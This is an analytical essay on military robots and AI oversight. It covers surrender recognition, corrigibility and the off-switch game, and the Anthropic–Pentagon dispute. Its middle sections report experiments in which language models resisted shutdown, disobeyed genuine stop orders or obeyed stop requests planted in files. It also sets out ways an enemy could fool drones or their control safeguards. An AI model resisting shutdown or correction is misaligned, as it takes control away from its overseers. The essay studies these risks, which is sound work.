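Some people with no authority over a robot can still oblige its users to make it hold fire. Article 41 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", as long as that person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. It also protects people who cannot defend themselves because of wounds or sickness. An unconscious soldier cannot signal, so a robot that looks only for raised hands would miss some of the people the article protects.

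Soldiers already surrender to machines. Small Wars Journal describes Russians near Borova who held up cardboard signs to drones in July 2025, before Ukrainian infantry arrived. Three more surrendered to an armed ground vehicle in January 2026, according to Charter97 (2026), a Belarusian news site. *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation* (Kottasová and Vlasova, 2026) reports that in October Ukraine announced the capture of more than 250 Russians in an operation that used heavily armed ground robots. CNN could not verify the claim. Operators controlled those robots from distant command centers, so a person could decide how to respond to a surrender, but no operator can do that for a robot that has lost its link.

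A planner that defends against prompt injection by ignoring all written text in its surroundings will ignore a false detour notice, but it may also ignore a cardboard sign that says "we surrender."

A robot can avoid this problem by treating such signals as evidence about the scene and never as commands. In AuthGuard-R's notation, a surrender changes the state *s* but not the mission *M*. The safety test *S*(*s*, *a*) then gives 0 for firing at the man with the sign, while the robot continues to guard the bridge. If the sign also reads "go back to your base", the robot stays where it is. Likewise, if someone shouts that there are children in the cellar, the robot should hold fire and look again, but that person should not control where it goes.

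### Recognizing a surrender

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, doubted that robots could reliably recognize surrender. In *Twenty Seconds to Comply* (Sparrow, 2015), he argues that telling whether soldiers have dropped their weapons and left cover is much harder than identifying them as soldiers. The signals of surrender also vary between countries and kinds of unit, so a robot would have to recognize the intention to surrender.

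*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) replies that the law requires people surrendering to make their intention clear, for example by laying down arms and raising both hands, so attackers don't have to guess it. It adds that machines can recognize those patterns. This is the better reading of Article 41, and computer vision has improved greatly since Sparrow wrote. But the paper gives no error rates for smoke, darkness or a person half hidden by a wall, and those conditions are common in battle.

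The article also points out that the law judges attackers by the information reasonably available to them. A pilot making fast passes over a trench may not be able to see who is wounded, while a soldier clearing it on foot often can. A ground robot ten meters away with good cameras is more like the soldier. An army could not escape the duty by fitting worse cameras, because commanders must take a weapon's limits into account when deciding where to send it.

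Requiring a robot to ask a human before firing would help, but Sparrow points out that a robot that fails to detect a surrender cannot detect the need to ask about it, so it would have to request permission for every attack. This is impossible without a communications link, and even with one it is often too slow. Sparrow also considers having military units carry "surrender beacons", which a robot could detect more easily than a gesture, though an enemy could switch one on in bad faith.

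### Feigned surrender

Pretending to surrender in order to attack is *perfidy*, which the law of war forbids, but it could still work well against robots. Sparrow describes soldiers who signal surrender whenever a robot is in a position to kill them and start fighting again once it moves on. The robot may have no way to take them prisoner. DCAF's *The legal and practical elements of surrender in international humanitarian law* divides surrender into an attempt, its processing and its completion, and a robot on its own may be unable to carry out the last two.

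Sparrow argues that soldiers who sincerely surrender to a robot may be entitled to take up arms again after a reasonable time if no troops come to collect them. Their enemies might then start to see every surrender to a robot as a trick. An army that sends robots forward alone therefore needs people who can reach the prisoners, or a drone that can lead them back, as Ukrainian operators have done with loudspeakers.

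Until someone arrives, the robot can avoid firing on the people who signaled surrender, keep watching them and record what they do. The protection should cover only them, so that one man with his hands up does not shield a machine-gun crew 50 meters away. He loses that protection if he picks up a rifle and fires.

A robot can accept a surrender on weaker evidence than a soldier can, because a mistake may destroy only the machine. By the earlier rule, it should hold fire when the chance that a surrender is genuine is greater than *B*/(*A* + *B*), where *A* is now the harm from shooting someone who has really surrendered and *B* the harm from trusting a fake. If *A* is 99 times *B*, any chance above 1 per cent is enough. When friendly soldiers are following close behind, *B* is much larger and so is the threshold. The law limits this calculation because it protects anyone who clearly surrenders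 and commits no hostile act, whatever the risk to the robot.

After a few false surrenders, commanders will probably want their robots updated to be less likely to accept a surrender as real. The Lieber Institute's *Legal Reviews of Autonomous Weapons at the Tactical Edge* examines the conflict between the need to change weapons quickly to counter deception and the duty to review those changes for legality. Skipping the review would be especially dangerous in this case, because a small change to how the software interprets raised hands could make the robot fire on people who are really surrendering.

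## Does resistance to manipulation weaken human correction?

A robot can receive a stop order with a valid signature and still not stop, if its planner does not act on the order. *Corrigibility* is a system's disposition to accept correction and shutdown by its legitimate overseers. As Thorstad (2026) explains in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Nate Soares and colleagues defined it in four parts in 2015. A corrigible agent tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, does not manipulate or deceive them, tends to repair broken safety measures such as a shutdown button, and stays correctable as it changes.

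*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to its legitimate principals, from a "submissive" one, which follows any instruction, even a malicious one. By that definition, a robot can reject a forged stop order without being any less corrigible. But making a robot less likely to obey an enemy may also make it more likely to ignore its commander by mistake.

### The off-switch game

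The best-known model of why a robot might let someone switch it off comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*. It is a piece of mathematics, not an experiment. A robot is considering an action and wants to do what is best for a human, but it is unsure whether the action will help or harm her. She knows, but she could not write down everything she wanted in advance. The robot can do one of three things:

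- act at once, bypassing her;
- propose the action and wait, so that she can either allow it or switch the robot off; or
- switch itself off.

Switching off has a value of zero. The robot's incentive to wait, Δ, is the value of waiting minus the value of its best alternative:

Δ = E[π(*U*) × *U*] − max(E[*U*], 0)

Here *U* is the action's value to the human, π(*U*) is the chance that she allows it, and E means the average over everything the robot considers possible. If she always allows good actions and stops bad ones, Δ is never negative, because a robot that waits still carries out every good action and avoids every bad one. It has no reason to disable the switch, even if it is almost certain that the action is good.

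The argument fails if the robot is as likely to be switched off during a good action as during a bad one. Lightning could turn the robot off in this way, so the robot would gain nothing by leaving itself exposed to it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool. The car should not offer the toddler an off switch, because the toddler cannot judge when to use it. From the commander's point of view, an enemy would be an even worse judge.

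### An impostor at the switch

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate how much doubt would justify a robot in ignoring the switch. Suppose an action has a 60 per cent chance of being worth +1 and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −1. Acting without deferring is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. A genuine overseer stops only bad actions, so deferring to one is worth 0.6 on average, and the robot should defer.

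Now let *q* be the chance that the person at the switch is an impostor, and suppose that impostors always press stop. Deferring then pays off only when the overseer is genuine and the action is good, so its value falls to 0.6(1 − *q*). Acting at once becomes the better choice when

0.6(1 − *q*) < 0.2, or *q* > 2/3

A robot that maximizes expected value therefore ignores the switch once the chance of an impostor exceeds two thirds. The threshold is the same if the robot decides whether to comply only after someone presses stop. An impostor who always let the robot go ahead would not give it a reason to ignore the switch, because deferring to that person is never worse than acting at once.

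The example is a special case of a formula that Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues derived in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (2017) for people who sometimes choose wrongly:

Value of deferring = *p*<sup>+</sup>*r*<sup>+</sup>*e*<sup>+</sup> + *p*<sup>−</sup>(1 − *r*<sup>−</sup>)*e*<sup>−</sup>

A plus sign marks cases where the action is good, and a minus sign marks cases where it is bad. For each kind of case, *p* is its probability, *e* is the action's average value and *r* is the chance that the person decides correctly. Impostors who always press stop are right whenever the action is bad, so *r*<sup>−</sup> is 1, and wrong whenever it is good, so *r*<sup>+</sup> is 1 − *q*.

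The robot's confidence in its own plan matters as much as its doubts about the person. If it believes that the action is good with probability *p*, and the payoffs stay at +1 and −1, it ignores the switch once *q* exceeds (1 − *p*)/*p*:

| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Ignores the switch when *q* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| **60%** | 0.20 | 67% |
| **80%** | 0.60 | 25% |
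| **90%** | 0.80 | 11% |
| **99%** | 0.98 | 1% |

An enemy can therefore weaken a commander's control without impersonating anyone, by planting evidence that makes the robot more confident in a bad action. *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that the case for deference weakens when an agent is overconfident or treats the human as irrational. Giving more weight to harm strengthens that case. If a bad action counts as a loss of 9 instead of 1, a robot that is 90 per cent confident never gains by ignoring the switch.

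Some defenses against impostors raise *q* and others lower it. Training a robot to suspect manipulation raises its estimate of *q* for every message, including genuine ones. If the true chance of an impostor is 5 per cent but training has pushed the robot's estimate above two thirds, the robot will act rather than defer, gaining an average of 0.2 instead of 0.57.

Authentication lowers *q* for the messages that pass. Suppose nine in ten people sending stop orders were impostors, but only 1 per cent of impostors could produce a valid signature. If every genuine order was signed, the chance that a signed order came from an impostor would be about 8 per cent, far below the two-thirds threshold.

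A stop that works outside the robot's reasoning, such as a circuit that cuts power to its weapon, does not depend on the robot's estimate of *q*, but it still needs its own protection against impostors.

The game leaves out a lot. Language models do not calculate *q* before they reply, and the mathematics cannot show whether they behave as if they did. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also assume that the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. They acknowledge that a robot with other sources might have an incentive to disable its switch, learn more and then decide for itself. A military robot has many such sources, including its cameras and reports from other robots.

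### Corrections that change too little

A robot may resist correction even when it is sure who is giving the order. *The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) describes six ways in which commanders could lose control of military AI agents. Two of them concern correction, and neither can occur in a drone that only flies between fixed waypoints. In *belief resistance*, the agent gives its own evidence more weight than the operator's judgment. In *correction absorption*, it formally accepts a correction but fits it into its existing plan, so that little changes.

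Sahoo proposes measuring absorption with a *correction impact ratio*:

CIR = actual change in behavior ÷ intended change in behavior

A ratio of 1 means that the correction had its full effect, and a ratio near 0 means that it had almost none. Sahoo proposes that an armed force certify an agent only if the agent scores at least 0.9 on large corrections, such as an order to abort, and at least 0.6 on moderate ones.

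Sahoo illustrates this with eight surveillance drones watching a river crossing. After 23 minutes, an enemy feeds in false sensor data that suggests a valuable target nearby, and three of the drones accept it. Five minutes later the commander tells all eight to disregard the target. Two of the three deceived drones comply. The third acknowledges the order but moves only 40 per cent of its sensor time elsewhere, which gives it a ratio of 0.4. The control system then limits every drone to reversible actions, and the commander resets the third drone's beliefs about the target so it can rebuild them from verified sources. By minute 45 the mission is back to normal.

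Sahoo invented the scenario and its numbers to show how the proposed system would work, and acknowledges that the measures still need calibration. The thresholds are also proposals, and 0.9 looks too low for some orders. If a commander told ten armed robots to cease fire and nine of them did, the correction might score 0.9 and pass.

The scenario is still useful because it shows a case where resisting manipulation supports human correction. The third drone resisted its commander because an enemy had deceived it, so keeping out the false data would have made the drone easier to correct. But a defense that made it suspicious of orders could have made it harder to correct. An enemy trying to protect a real target would also say "Disregard that target," so a drone trained to expect such tricks might have ignored its commander completely.

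An enemy can attack the safeguards meant to keep humans in control. In Sahoo's design, a control system outside the agent's planning takes away some of the agent's tools when the overall measure of human control falls too low. An enemy could feed in odd data to lower that measure, causing the system to restrain drones that were working properly. It could also fake evidence that a good sensor had been compromised, so that the commander erased the agent's accurate beliefs. Sahoo calls such attacks "denial-of-governance" and suggests hiding the thresholds and varying them at random.

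### Do language models resist shutdown?

In experiments, some language models have resisted shutdown with no enemy involved. Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2026), in *Incomplete Tasks Induce Shutdown Resistance in Some Frontier LLMs*, ran more than 100,000 trials on thirteen models. Each model worked through a list of math problems, requesting them one at a time. Partway through, it saw a notice that requesting the next problem would shut it down. The researchers counted a model as resisting if it prevented the shutdown and continued with the problems.

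According to Thorstad, the three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, resisted shutdown in 88 to 95 per cent of trials. When the user's message told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 0 per cent for GPT-5 and 2 per cent for o3, but only to 72 per cent for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67 per cent of trials when told that shutdown took priority over the task, but in only 2 per cent when told that it took priority over every other instruction.

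Some models resisted in up to 97 per cent of trials despite an explicit instruction not to. Models obeyed the instruction less often when it was in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives a model before a conversation starts. This is awkward for a robot's designers, because the system prompt is the obvious place for a permanent rule about stopping.

Palisade Research's *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models, on robots!* describes a similar test on a physical machine. A language model controlled a robot dog and had to patrol a room with a large red shutdown button. When the model saw a person press the button, it acted to prevent the shutdown in 3 of 10 trials with the real robot and 52 of 100 in simulation. Explicit instructions to allow shutdown made this resistance rarer in simulation but did not end it. With only ten trials, the true rate for the real robot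 could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent.

Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* offers a mundane explanation. The user had asked the model both to finish the problems and to accept a shutdown that would stop it from finishing, without always saying which mattered more. In DeepMind's version of the math test, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied immediately in only 7 per cent of 1,000 trials. The rate rose to 84 per cent when the researchers told the model in advance to accept shutdown, and to 100 per cent when they added that shutdown took priority and explained how to comply. The model still complied every time when they told it a newer model would replace it. It also complied every time when the shutdown came after the task.

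The same clear instructions worked on o3 and o4-mini. In a small replication published by BlueDot, which runs AI safety courses, the instructions cut o4-mini's resistance from about 15 per cent to zero in 100 trials. DeepMind does not claim that the instructions would work everywhere, and it does not rule out a mild preference for self-preservation. But its explanation fits the results better than a survival drive does, and even the title of Schlatter and colleagues' paper attributes the resistance to incomplete tasks.

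Thorstad adds that the math experiment involved a single task with nothing serious at stake, and that most of the persistent resistance came from one model, Grok 4. These are good reasons not to conclude that AI would resist shutdown during a catastrophe, the claim Thorstad examines. They are less reassuring to a commander, because a robot on patrol almost always has an unfinished task, and people could die if it ignored even 2 per cent of orders to cease fire.

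Telling a robot clearly that stopping comes first takes little effort and seems to help a great deal. But if the robot gives that priority to anything that looks like a stop order, an enemy can stop it with a fake one.

### Steering by owners and by attackers

*Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs* (Hoscilowicz, 2026) describes the conflict between resisting manipulation and accepting correction as a dilemma between safety and security. *Authorized steerability* is the ability of a model's builders and users to get the behavior they intend. *Unauthorized steerability* is the ability of attackers to get behavior that the builders forbid. Safety requires high authorized steerability and security requires low unauthorized steerability, but the methods that work for builders and users often work for attackers too.

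Hoscilowicz tested six versions of Qwen3, an open model, on 76 scenarios that might lead a model to avoid shutdown, copy itself or escape monitoring. Each prompt ended with a short text that either encouraged or prohibited such behavior, and another language model judged the responses. The larger instruction-trained version showed the behavior in 81.7 per cent of responses when the text encouraged it and 2.8 per cent when the text prohibited it.

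In the larger version without instruction training, by comparison, the rate was 60.0 per cent with the encouraging text and 25.4 per cent with the prohibiting one. Instruction training therefore seems to have made the model easier to restrain and easier to lead astray. The smaller versions showed the same pattern.

This supports the idea that the two kinds of steering increase together, but the study did not test an owner against an attacker. The same researcher wrote both texts, and either would work for anyone who could add to the prompt. Hoscilowicz also did not try to make a model resist attackers and then check whether its owner could still restrain it.

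Whether resistance to manipulation weakens human correction of a robot depends largely on who can write to its planner's instructions. An enemy who can only hold up a sign has less access than a commander who sets the system prompt, and designers can widen that gap. The gap may disappear if the enemy captures a robot that carries its model on board, because an attacker with a copy of an open model can retrain it. Hoscilowicz considers keeping the model's internal parameters private the only widely used way to favor owners over attackers, but a robot that has to work without a radio link cannot leave its model safely on a server.

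### Has anyone tested the trade-off directly?

No published study appears to have made a military robot harder to manipulate and then measured whether it obeyed its legitimate overseers less. Some findings on civilian systems suggest that it could. Instructions that protected a household robot from false warnings also made it miss real hazards, and language models refused defenders more often when they stated their authority. But the household warnings came from bystanders rather than overseers, and the defenders were asking the models for help, not ordering them to stop.

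Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) ran the closest test in *ShutdownMod*. They inserted stop requests into recordings of AI agents doing software work and had seven models respond as the agent. In the main test, every request was genuine, and the models could have its signature checked before deciding whether to obey. Across 63,000 trials, the models disobeyed between 0.8 and 3.6 per cent of the requests, depending on the type of work.

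An earlier round had no signatures and named no trusted operator. The researchers also hid stop requests in files that the models read during command-line tasks, where the right response was to ignore them. The results for those tasks were:

| Model | Genuine requests disobeyed, with signature check | Genuine requests disobeyed, without check | Same, for the planted wording only | Planted requests obeyed |
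|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 1.1% | 4.0% | 0% | 26 of 32 |
| **Grok 4.6** | 0.4% | 7.3% | 0% | 15 of 32 |
| **GPT-5.6-Sol** | 0.3% | 3.7% | 0% | 12 of 32 |
| **DeepSeek V4 Pro** | 8.5% | 6.7% | 0% | 5 of 32 |
| **Kimi K3** | 3.9% | 29.1% | 0% | 5 of 32 |
| **Fable 5** | 0.0% | 23.0% | 4% | 1 of 32 |
| **Qwen 3.8 27B** | 11.7% | 47.5% | 18% | 0 of 32 |

Biyani and colleagues conclude that models with no way to check a request's source "trade one failure for the other". The second and last columns of figures give this some support. Models that disobeyed more genuine requests tended to obey fewer planted ones (rank correlation about −0.7), but with only seven models, a correlation that strong could arise by chance.

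The trade-off between resisting planted requests and obeying genuine ones mostly disappears when both use the same wording. The planted requests all announced that a human overseer had ordered an emergency halt, while the genuine ones used six wordings, including a warning that the model had nearly used up its budget. When a genuine request used the emergency wording, five of the seven models always obeyed it. Two of those five, DeepSeek and Kimi, obeyed only 5 of the 32 planted copies. Fable 5 obeyed nearly all the genuine requests in this wording and just one planted copy. Only Qwen resisted the planted requests but was also substantially less obedient to genuine ones. The samples are small, with about 50 genuine requests per model in this wording, but the results suggest that some models can distinguish an order from text in a file without needing a signature.

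Suspicion appears to have caused some of the disobedience, judging by the models' stated reasons. In the command-line tasks with a signature check, 39 per cent of the disobedient responses described the genuine request as suspicious. Most of these responses came from Qwen, and few used the check. This is the clearest sign so far that wariness of manipulation can make a model ignore a legitimate stop order, although a model's stated reason may not be the real one.

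The signature check was part of a package that made most models more obedient, as the off-switch game would predict. The package also included a named operator and a reminder in each request that it was signed, so the check may not account for all of the increase. Because every signature was valid, the test cannot show whether the models would have rejected a forgery. GPT-5.6-Sol obeyed almost every request in the command-line tasks but verified a signature in only 7 per cent of trials, so it might also have obeyed an unsigned request that was labelled as signed.

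Authentication also did not stop some models from carrying on when they knew the order was genuine. In tests using recordings of real developers' work, 61 per cent of the disobedient responses came after a successful check. Some models said they wanted to finish or submit their work first.

In *The Pushback Paradox*, Bühler, Exler and colleagues (2026) looked for models that a user can stop but not exploit. Twelve models played a game in which they could take a marshmallow or wait. In one version, waiting brought a larger reward but the user told the model to take the marshmallow, and a model that obeyed counted as exploitable. In the other, taking it brought a larger reward but the user told the model to wait, and a model that obeyed counted as stoppable.

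Seven models mostly followed both the instruction to wait and the instruction to take. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5-mini resisted both, and in 11 of its 20 trials Opus 4.6 called the instruction to wait a test or an attempt at manipulation. Only Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 could be stopped but not exploited. Opus 4.7 followed the instruction to wait in all 20 trials, compared with one for Opus 4.6, and neither ever followed the instruction to take. Bühler and colleagues infer that developers can design a model that people can stop but not exploit.

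That may be right, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. The two successful models waited in all 40 of their trials, so a model that preferred waiting would have got the same perfect score. Trials without an instruction could have ruled this out, but the test had none. Both instructions also came from the same user, so the test did not measure whether a model can tell an overseer from an enemy.

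*IH-Challenge* (2026) provides better evidence against a necessary trade-off because it compares a model before and after training. The researchers trained GPT-5-Mini to rank instructions by source, with a developer's rules above a user's request and text from a web page or tool below both. The trained model resisted prompt injection better and followed safety rules in its system prompt more closely. The same training therefore made the model harder for outsiders to steer and easier for its developers to steer. However, the safety rules were standing instructions, and a model that follows them may still ignore an order to stop when it has nearly finished a task.

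## Who decides what a military AI model will refuse?

Training such as IH-Challenge's determines whose instructions a model puts first, and the company that makes the model usually does that training. When a lieutenant orders a robot to scout a ridge, the company's engineers have already helped decide, perhaps a year earlier, whether it will go. This gives the engineers a part in the chain of command, although they hold no rank, answer to no general, and may work for a company the lieutenant has never heard of.

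A maker can affect refusals through a model's training, its terms of use and its later versions. Terms of use alone do not change what the model does. If they forbid customers to aim weapons with the model, it will still answer a soldier who asks it to aim one unless the maker also trained it to decline. Deleting the clause would not change the model's behavior either. The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon began over terms of use, but much of the argument in court was about training and new versions.

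### Two limits and a deadline

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the history, mostly from undisputed facts. American defense and intelligence agencies began using Anthropic's model, Claude, in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of Claude versions for national security work. The terms allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

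The Pentagon did not at first treat those limits as a security risk. While they were in force, it gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance, after 18 months of vetting, and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

In the fall of 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, a Pentagon AI platform. The Pentagon told Anthropic to drop every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two limits. On 9 January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to the whole industry by ordering officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services.

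Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. He defended the limit on surveillance by arguing that AI made possible things that existing law "was not written to address". Better models could remove the first objection, but removing the second would require new law.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns "understandable", but said that other vendors would never hold "any veto power" over the department. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. Otherwise he would designate the company a *supply-chain risk*, a label that lets the government exclude a supplier from sensitive systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The threats were inconsistent,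 because the second treated Claude as essential even though the first treated it as too dangerous to use.

Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, and had repeatedly offered to help it move to another supplier. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. About an hour later Hegseth announced the designation, accusing the company of trying "to seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. He also barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with Anthropic. Government lawyers later conceded that this ban had no statutory basis.

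The formal determination followed on 3 March. It relied on a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who called Anthropic an "unacceptable national security threat". On 4 March Michael emailed Amodei about a draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### What Anthropic could change after delivery

Michael's memo warned that Anthropic could disable Claude or alter its behavior in the middle of a military operation. The evidence in the California case contradicts this. It describes three layers of protection, which work differently in the commercial and military versions:

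| Layer | Commercial Claude | Claude Gov |
|---|---|---|
| **Training** | Anthropic shapes the model's behavior before release | Same |
| **Live safeguards** | Detect harmful use and can sometimes intervene | Record risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, and cannot intervene |
| **Terms of use** | More restrictions | Fewer restrictions, which Anthropic cannot enforce technically |

Once Claude Gov is running on a military system, Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or read what soldiers type into it. The company also cannot patch the model, so it has to train a new one to replace it. The Pentagon and outside cloud companies test each new model, and the Pentagon decides when to deploy it. By August the government had backed away from its claim about backdoor access. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model, which left "trust" as its only objection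 specific to Anthropic.

Anthropic therefore influences Claude Gov before delivery, and can do so again with each new version. If the Pentagon installed a version in March, it would work the same way in June, whatever Anthropic thought of the war by then. If the Pentagon replaced it in July, soldiers would get whatever refusals the new training had produced. The Pentagon could avoid this by keeping the March version, but that version would soon be out of date.

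Testing reduces the risk but does not remove it. Judge Rita Lin, who heard the California case, found that the government had offered no evidence that its tests would miss a flaw planted by Anthropic. The tests could still miss one, because a model with a backdoor can pass ordinary tests. Rare accidental refusals are also hard to find. If a new version wrongly refused one order in 1,000 at random, a test of 500 orders would miss the problem about 61 per cent of the time (0.999<sup>500</sup>). Any maker's model carries these risks, and Lin observed that many defense technology vendors could try to slip unwanted functions into an update.

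The findings apply only to models that run on the military's own systems. A maker that runs the model on its own servers could change or withdraw it overnight, which would immediately affect any robot that depended on those servers.

### Two courts and two definitions

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic twice, under two statutes, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its brief to the appeals court. One was Section 3252 of the laws governing the armed forces, and the other was the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. Challenges under the 2018 act go only to the federal appeals court in Washington, known as the D.C. Circuit, so two courts considered much the same events:

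| Date in 2026 | Court | Statute | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| **26 March** | California | Section 3252 | Temporarily blocks the designation |
| **8 April** | D.C. Circuit | 2018 act | Refuses to suspend the designation |
| **27 August** | California | Section 3252 | Sets the designation aside |
| **25 September** | D.C. Circuit | 2018 act | Upholds the designation, 2–1 |

In April the D.C. Circuit weighed the company's possible losses against the danger of judges managing how the military gets AI "during an active military conflict", according to MeriTalk. It decided the balance favored the government.

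Section 3252 is aimed at adversaries who might sabotage a military system, secretly add harmful functions to it or otherwise undermine it. Lin held that this means covert acts, and that a company does not become an adversary by insisting openly on contract terms. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand. She doubted that officials feared sabotage, partly because they had kept negotiating with the company and were discussing work with its newer model, Mythos. Her ruling left the Pentagon free to choose another vendor. The government was expected to appeal, according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026).

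Under the 2018 act's broader definition, the threat can come from "any person", not only an adversary, who might "manipulate" how a product is designed or works and so "deny" the user some function. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes extensively from the September opinion, in which Judge Gregory Katsas, joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the definition does not require a bad motive. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but they wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it".

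Anthropic had said it had no back door or remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behavior by training each new version, and that the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". On this view, Anthropic could deny the Pentagon a function without touching a deployed model. Katsas had raised a related concern in May. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) quotes him telling lawyers to set aside the kill switch, because the Pentagon would still worry that the model was unpredictable.

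The Pentagon also argued that Anthropic might actually use its influence. Michael cited an Anthropic executive who had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. Media reports in the case record linked this to the January raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Michael wrote that the episode raised doubts about whether Anthropic would disable its software. Anthropic suggested there had been a misunderstanding. Neither side in the California case disputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use. Michael identified nothing Anthropic had done to stop it.

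Katsas and Rao also rejected the free-speech claim. They thought the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic because the company refused an essential contract term, not because it had campaigned for AI regulation. They accepted Hegseth's choice of a "clean break" over a slow inquiry into every contractor's use of Claude.

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Because the statute lists "manipulate" alongside "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce unwanted function", she concluded that "manipulate" must also mean something deliberately subversive and deceptive, and so did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions". She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would also have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

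The majority is right about how much influence a maker has. Whoever trains each version helps decide what it refuses, so a customer that needs new versions cannot escape that influence by locking the maker out of the old ones. But every company that trains a model has this influence, so it cannot explain why one supplier is riskier than another. Anthropic stood out because it had refused a contract term and publicly explained why. Henderson's reading preserves the distinction that matters most to a commander in the field, between a supplier that states its limits and one that tampers in secret.

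The government's argument about subcontractors is better. The Pentagon can decline to buy Claude directly and still receive it inside another company's product. Lin thought ordinary procurement rules could probably handle this, but the majority had a practical worry about tracing every use.

The two rulings conflict less than the results suggest. The D.C. Circuit said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower definition in Section 3252. The courts disagree more directly about motive, because Lin found retaliation and the majority found a contract dispute.

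On 13 October Anthropic asked the panel or the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its petition that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors even without evidence of hostility. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) predicted on 20 November that the full court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. No decision appears to have become public by early December. The designation under the 2018 act therefore remains in force, while the one under Section 3252 does not.

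### OpenAI and "minimal refusal rates"

OpenAI signed an agreement to put its models on the Pentagon's classified networks on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. The company said it had secured red lines against autonomous killing and spying on Americans, but Biddle reports that the deal allows any use the government considers legal. If so, the red lines would change whenever the government changed its view of the law. A few days later OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that they might have opinions about particular military strikes, but "You don't get to weigh in on that." Techdirt quotes the remark from a partial transcript that CNBC reviewed.

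In September The Intercept published a contract document obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. The document, labelled P00003, describes "OpenAI Mission Models" as models that "are designed for national security use cases and have minimal refusal rates". OpenAI would have to test and refine these models, among other work. A separate document, signed by both sides on 6 February, indicates that OpenAI agreed to a version of P00003 that day.

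Both sides deny that this wording was in the final agreement. OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed it in a draft and removed it after OpenAI rejected it. The Pentagon says the phrase is not in any active contract with OpenAI. The Intercept had asked only for final documents, and none of those it received was marked as a draft. A government lawyer confirmed that the document was the executed contract, withdrew the confirmation within hours, and later said the document was not the final version.

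OpenAI's denial confirms that the Pentagon wanted the wording at some stage. It is unclear whether the final contract includes a similar requirement in other words. The February 27 version has the same heading about testing and refining the Mission Models, but the Pentagon blacked out all the text beneath it, and neither side has given The Intercept the full contract.

"Minimal refusal rates" and "any lawful use" are different demands. "Any lawful use" bars a maker from forbidding uses that the law allows. On a plain reading, a maker could accept that demand and still train a model to refuse an order to shoot prisoners, because shooting prisoners is unlawful. But such training would also make the model refuse some lawful orders, and the Pentagon could call each of those refusals a restriction on lawful use.

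A demand for "minimal refusal rates", as published, does not distinguish between lawful and unlawful requests. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told The Intercept that the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards". A contract to secure obedience to lawful orders alone would also have to cap how often the model complies with harmful requests.

### Should the government decide?

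Voters can remove a president, and Congress can question a defense secretary, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. A government that sends soldiers to war must know that their equipment will do what the law allows. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, Thayer (2026) argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty when an essential AI supplier "reserves control over lawful military uses". Thayer, a fellow at the America First Policy Institute, also filed a brief supporting the government.

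Some critics of the Pentagon share part of this concern. Khlaaf called it worrying that private companies were making determinations in warfare that are "ultimately state obligations". Companies could also set incompatible limits. Suppose a formation combines drones from three makers, and only one maker's model will attack a bridge that civilians also use. The commander would have to plan the attack around three company policies as well as the law.

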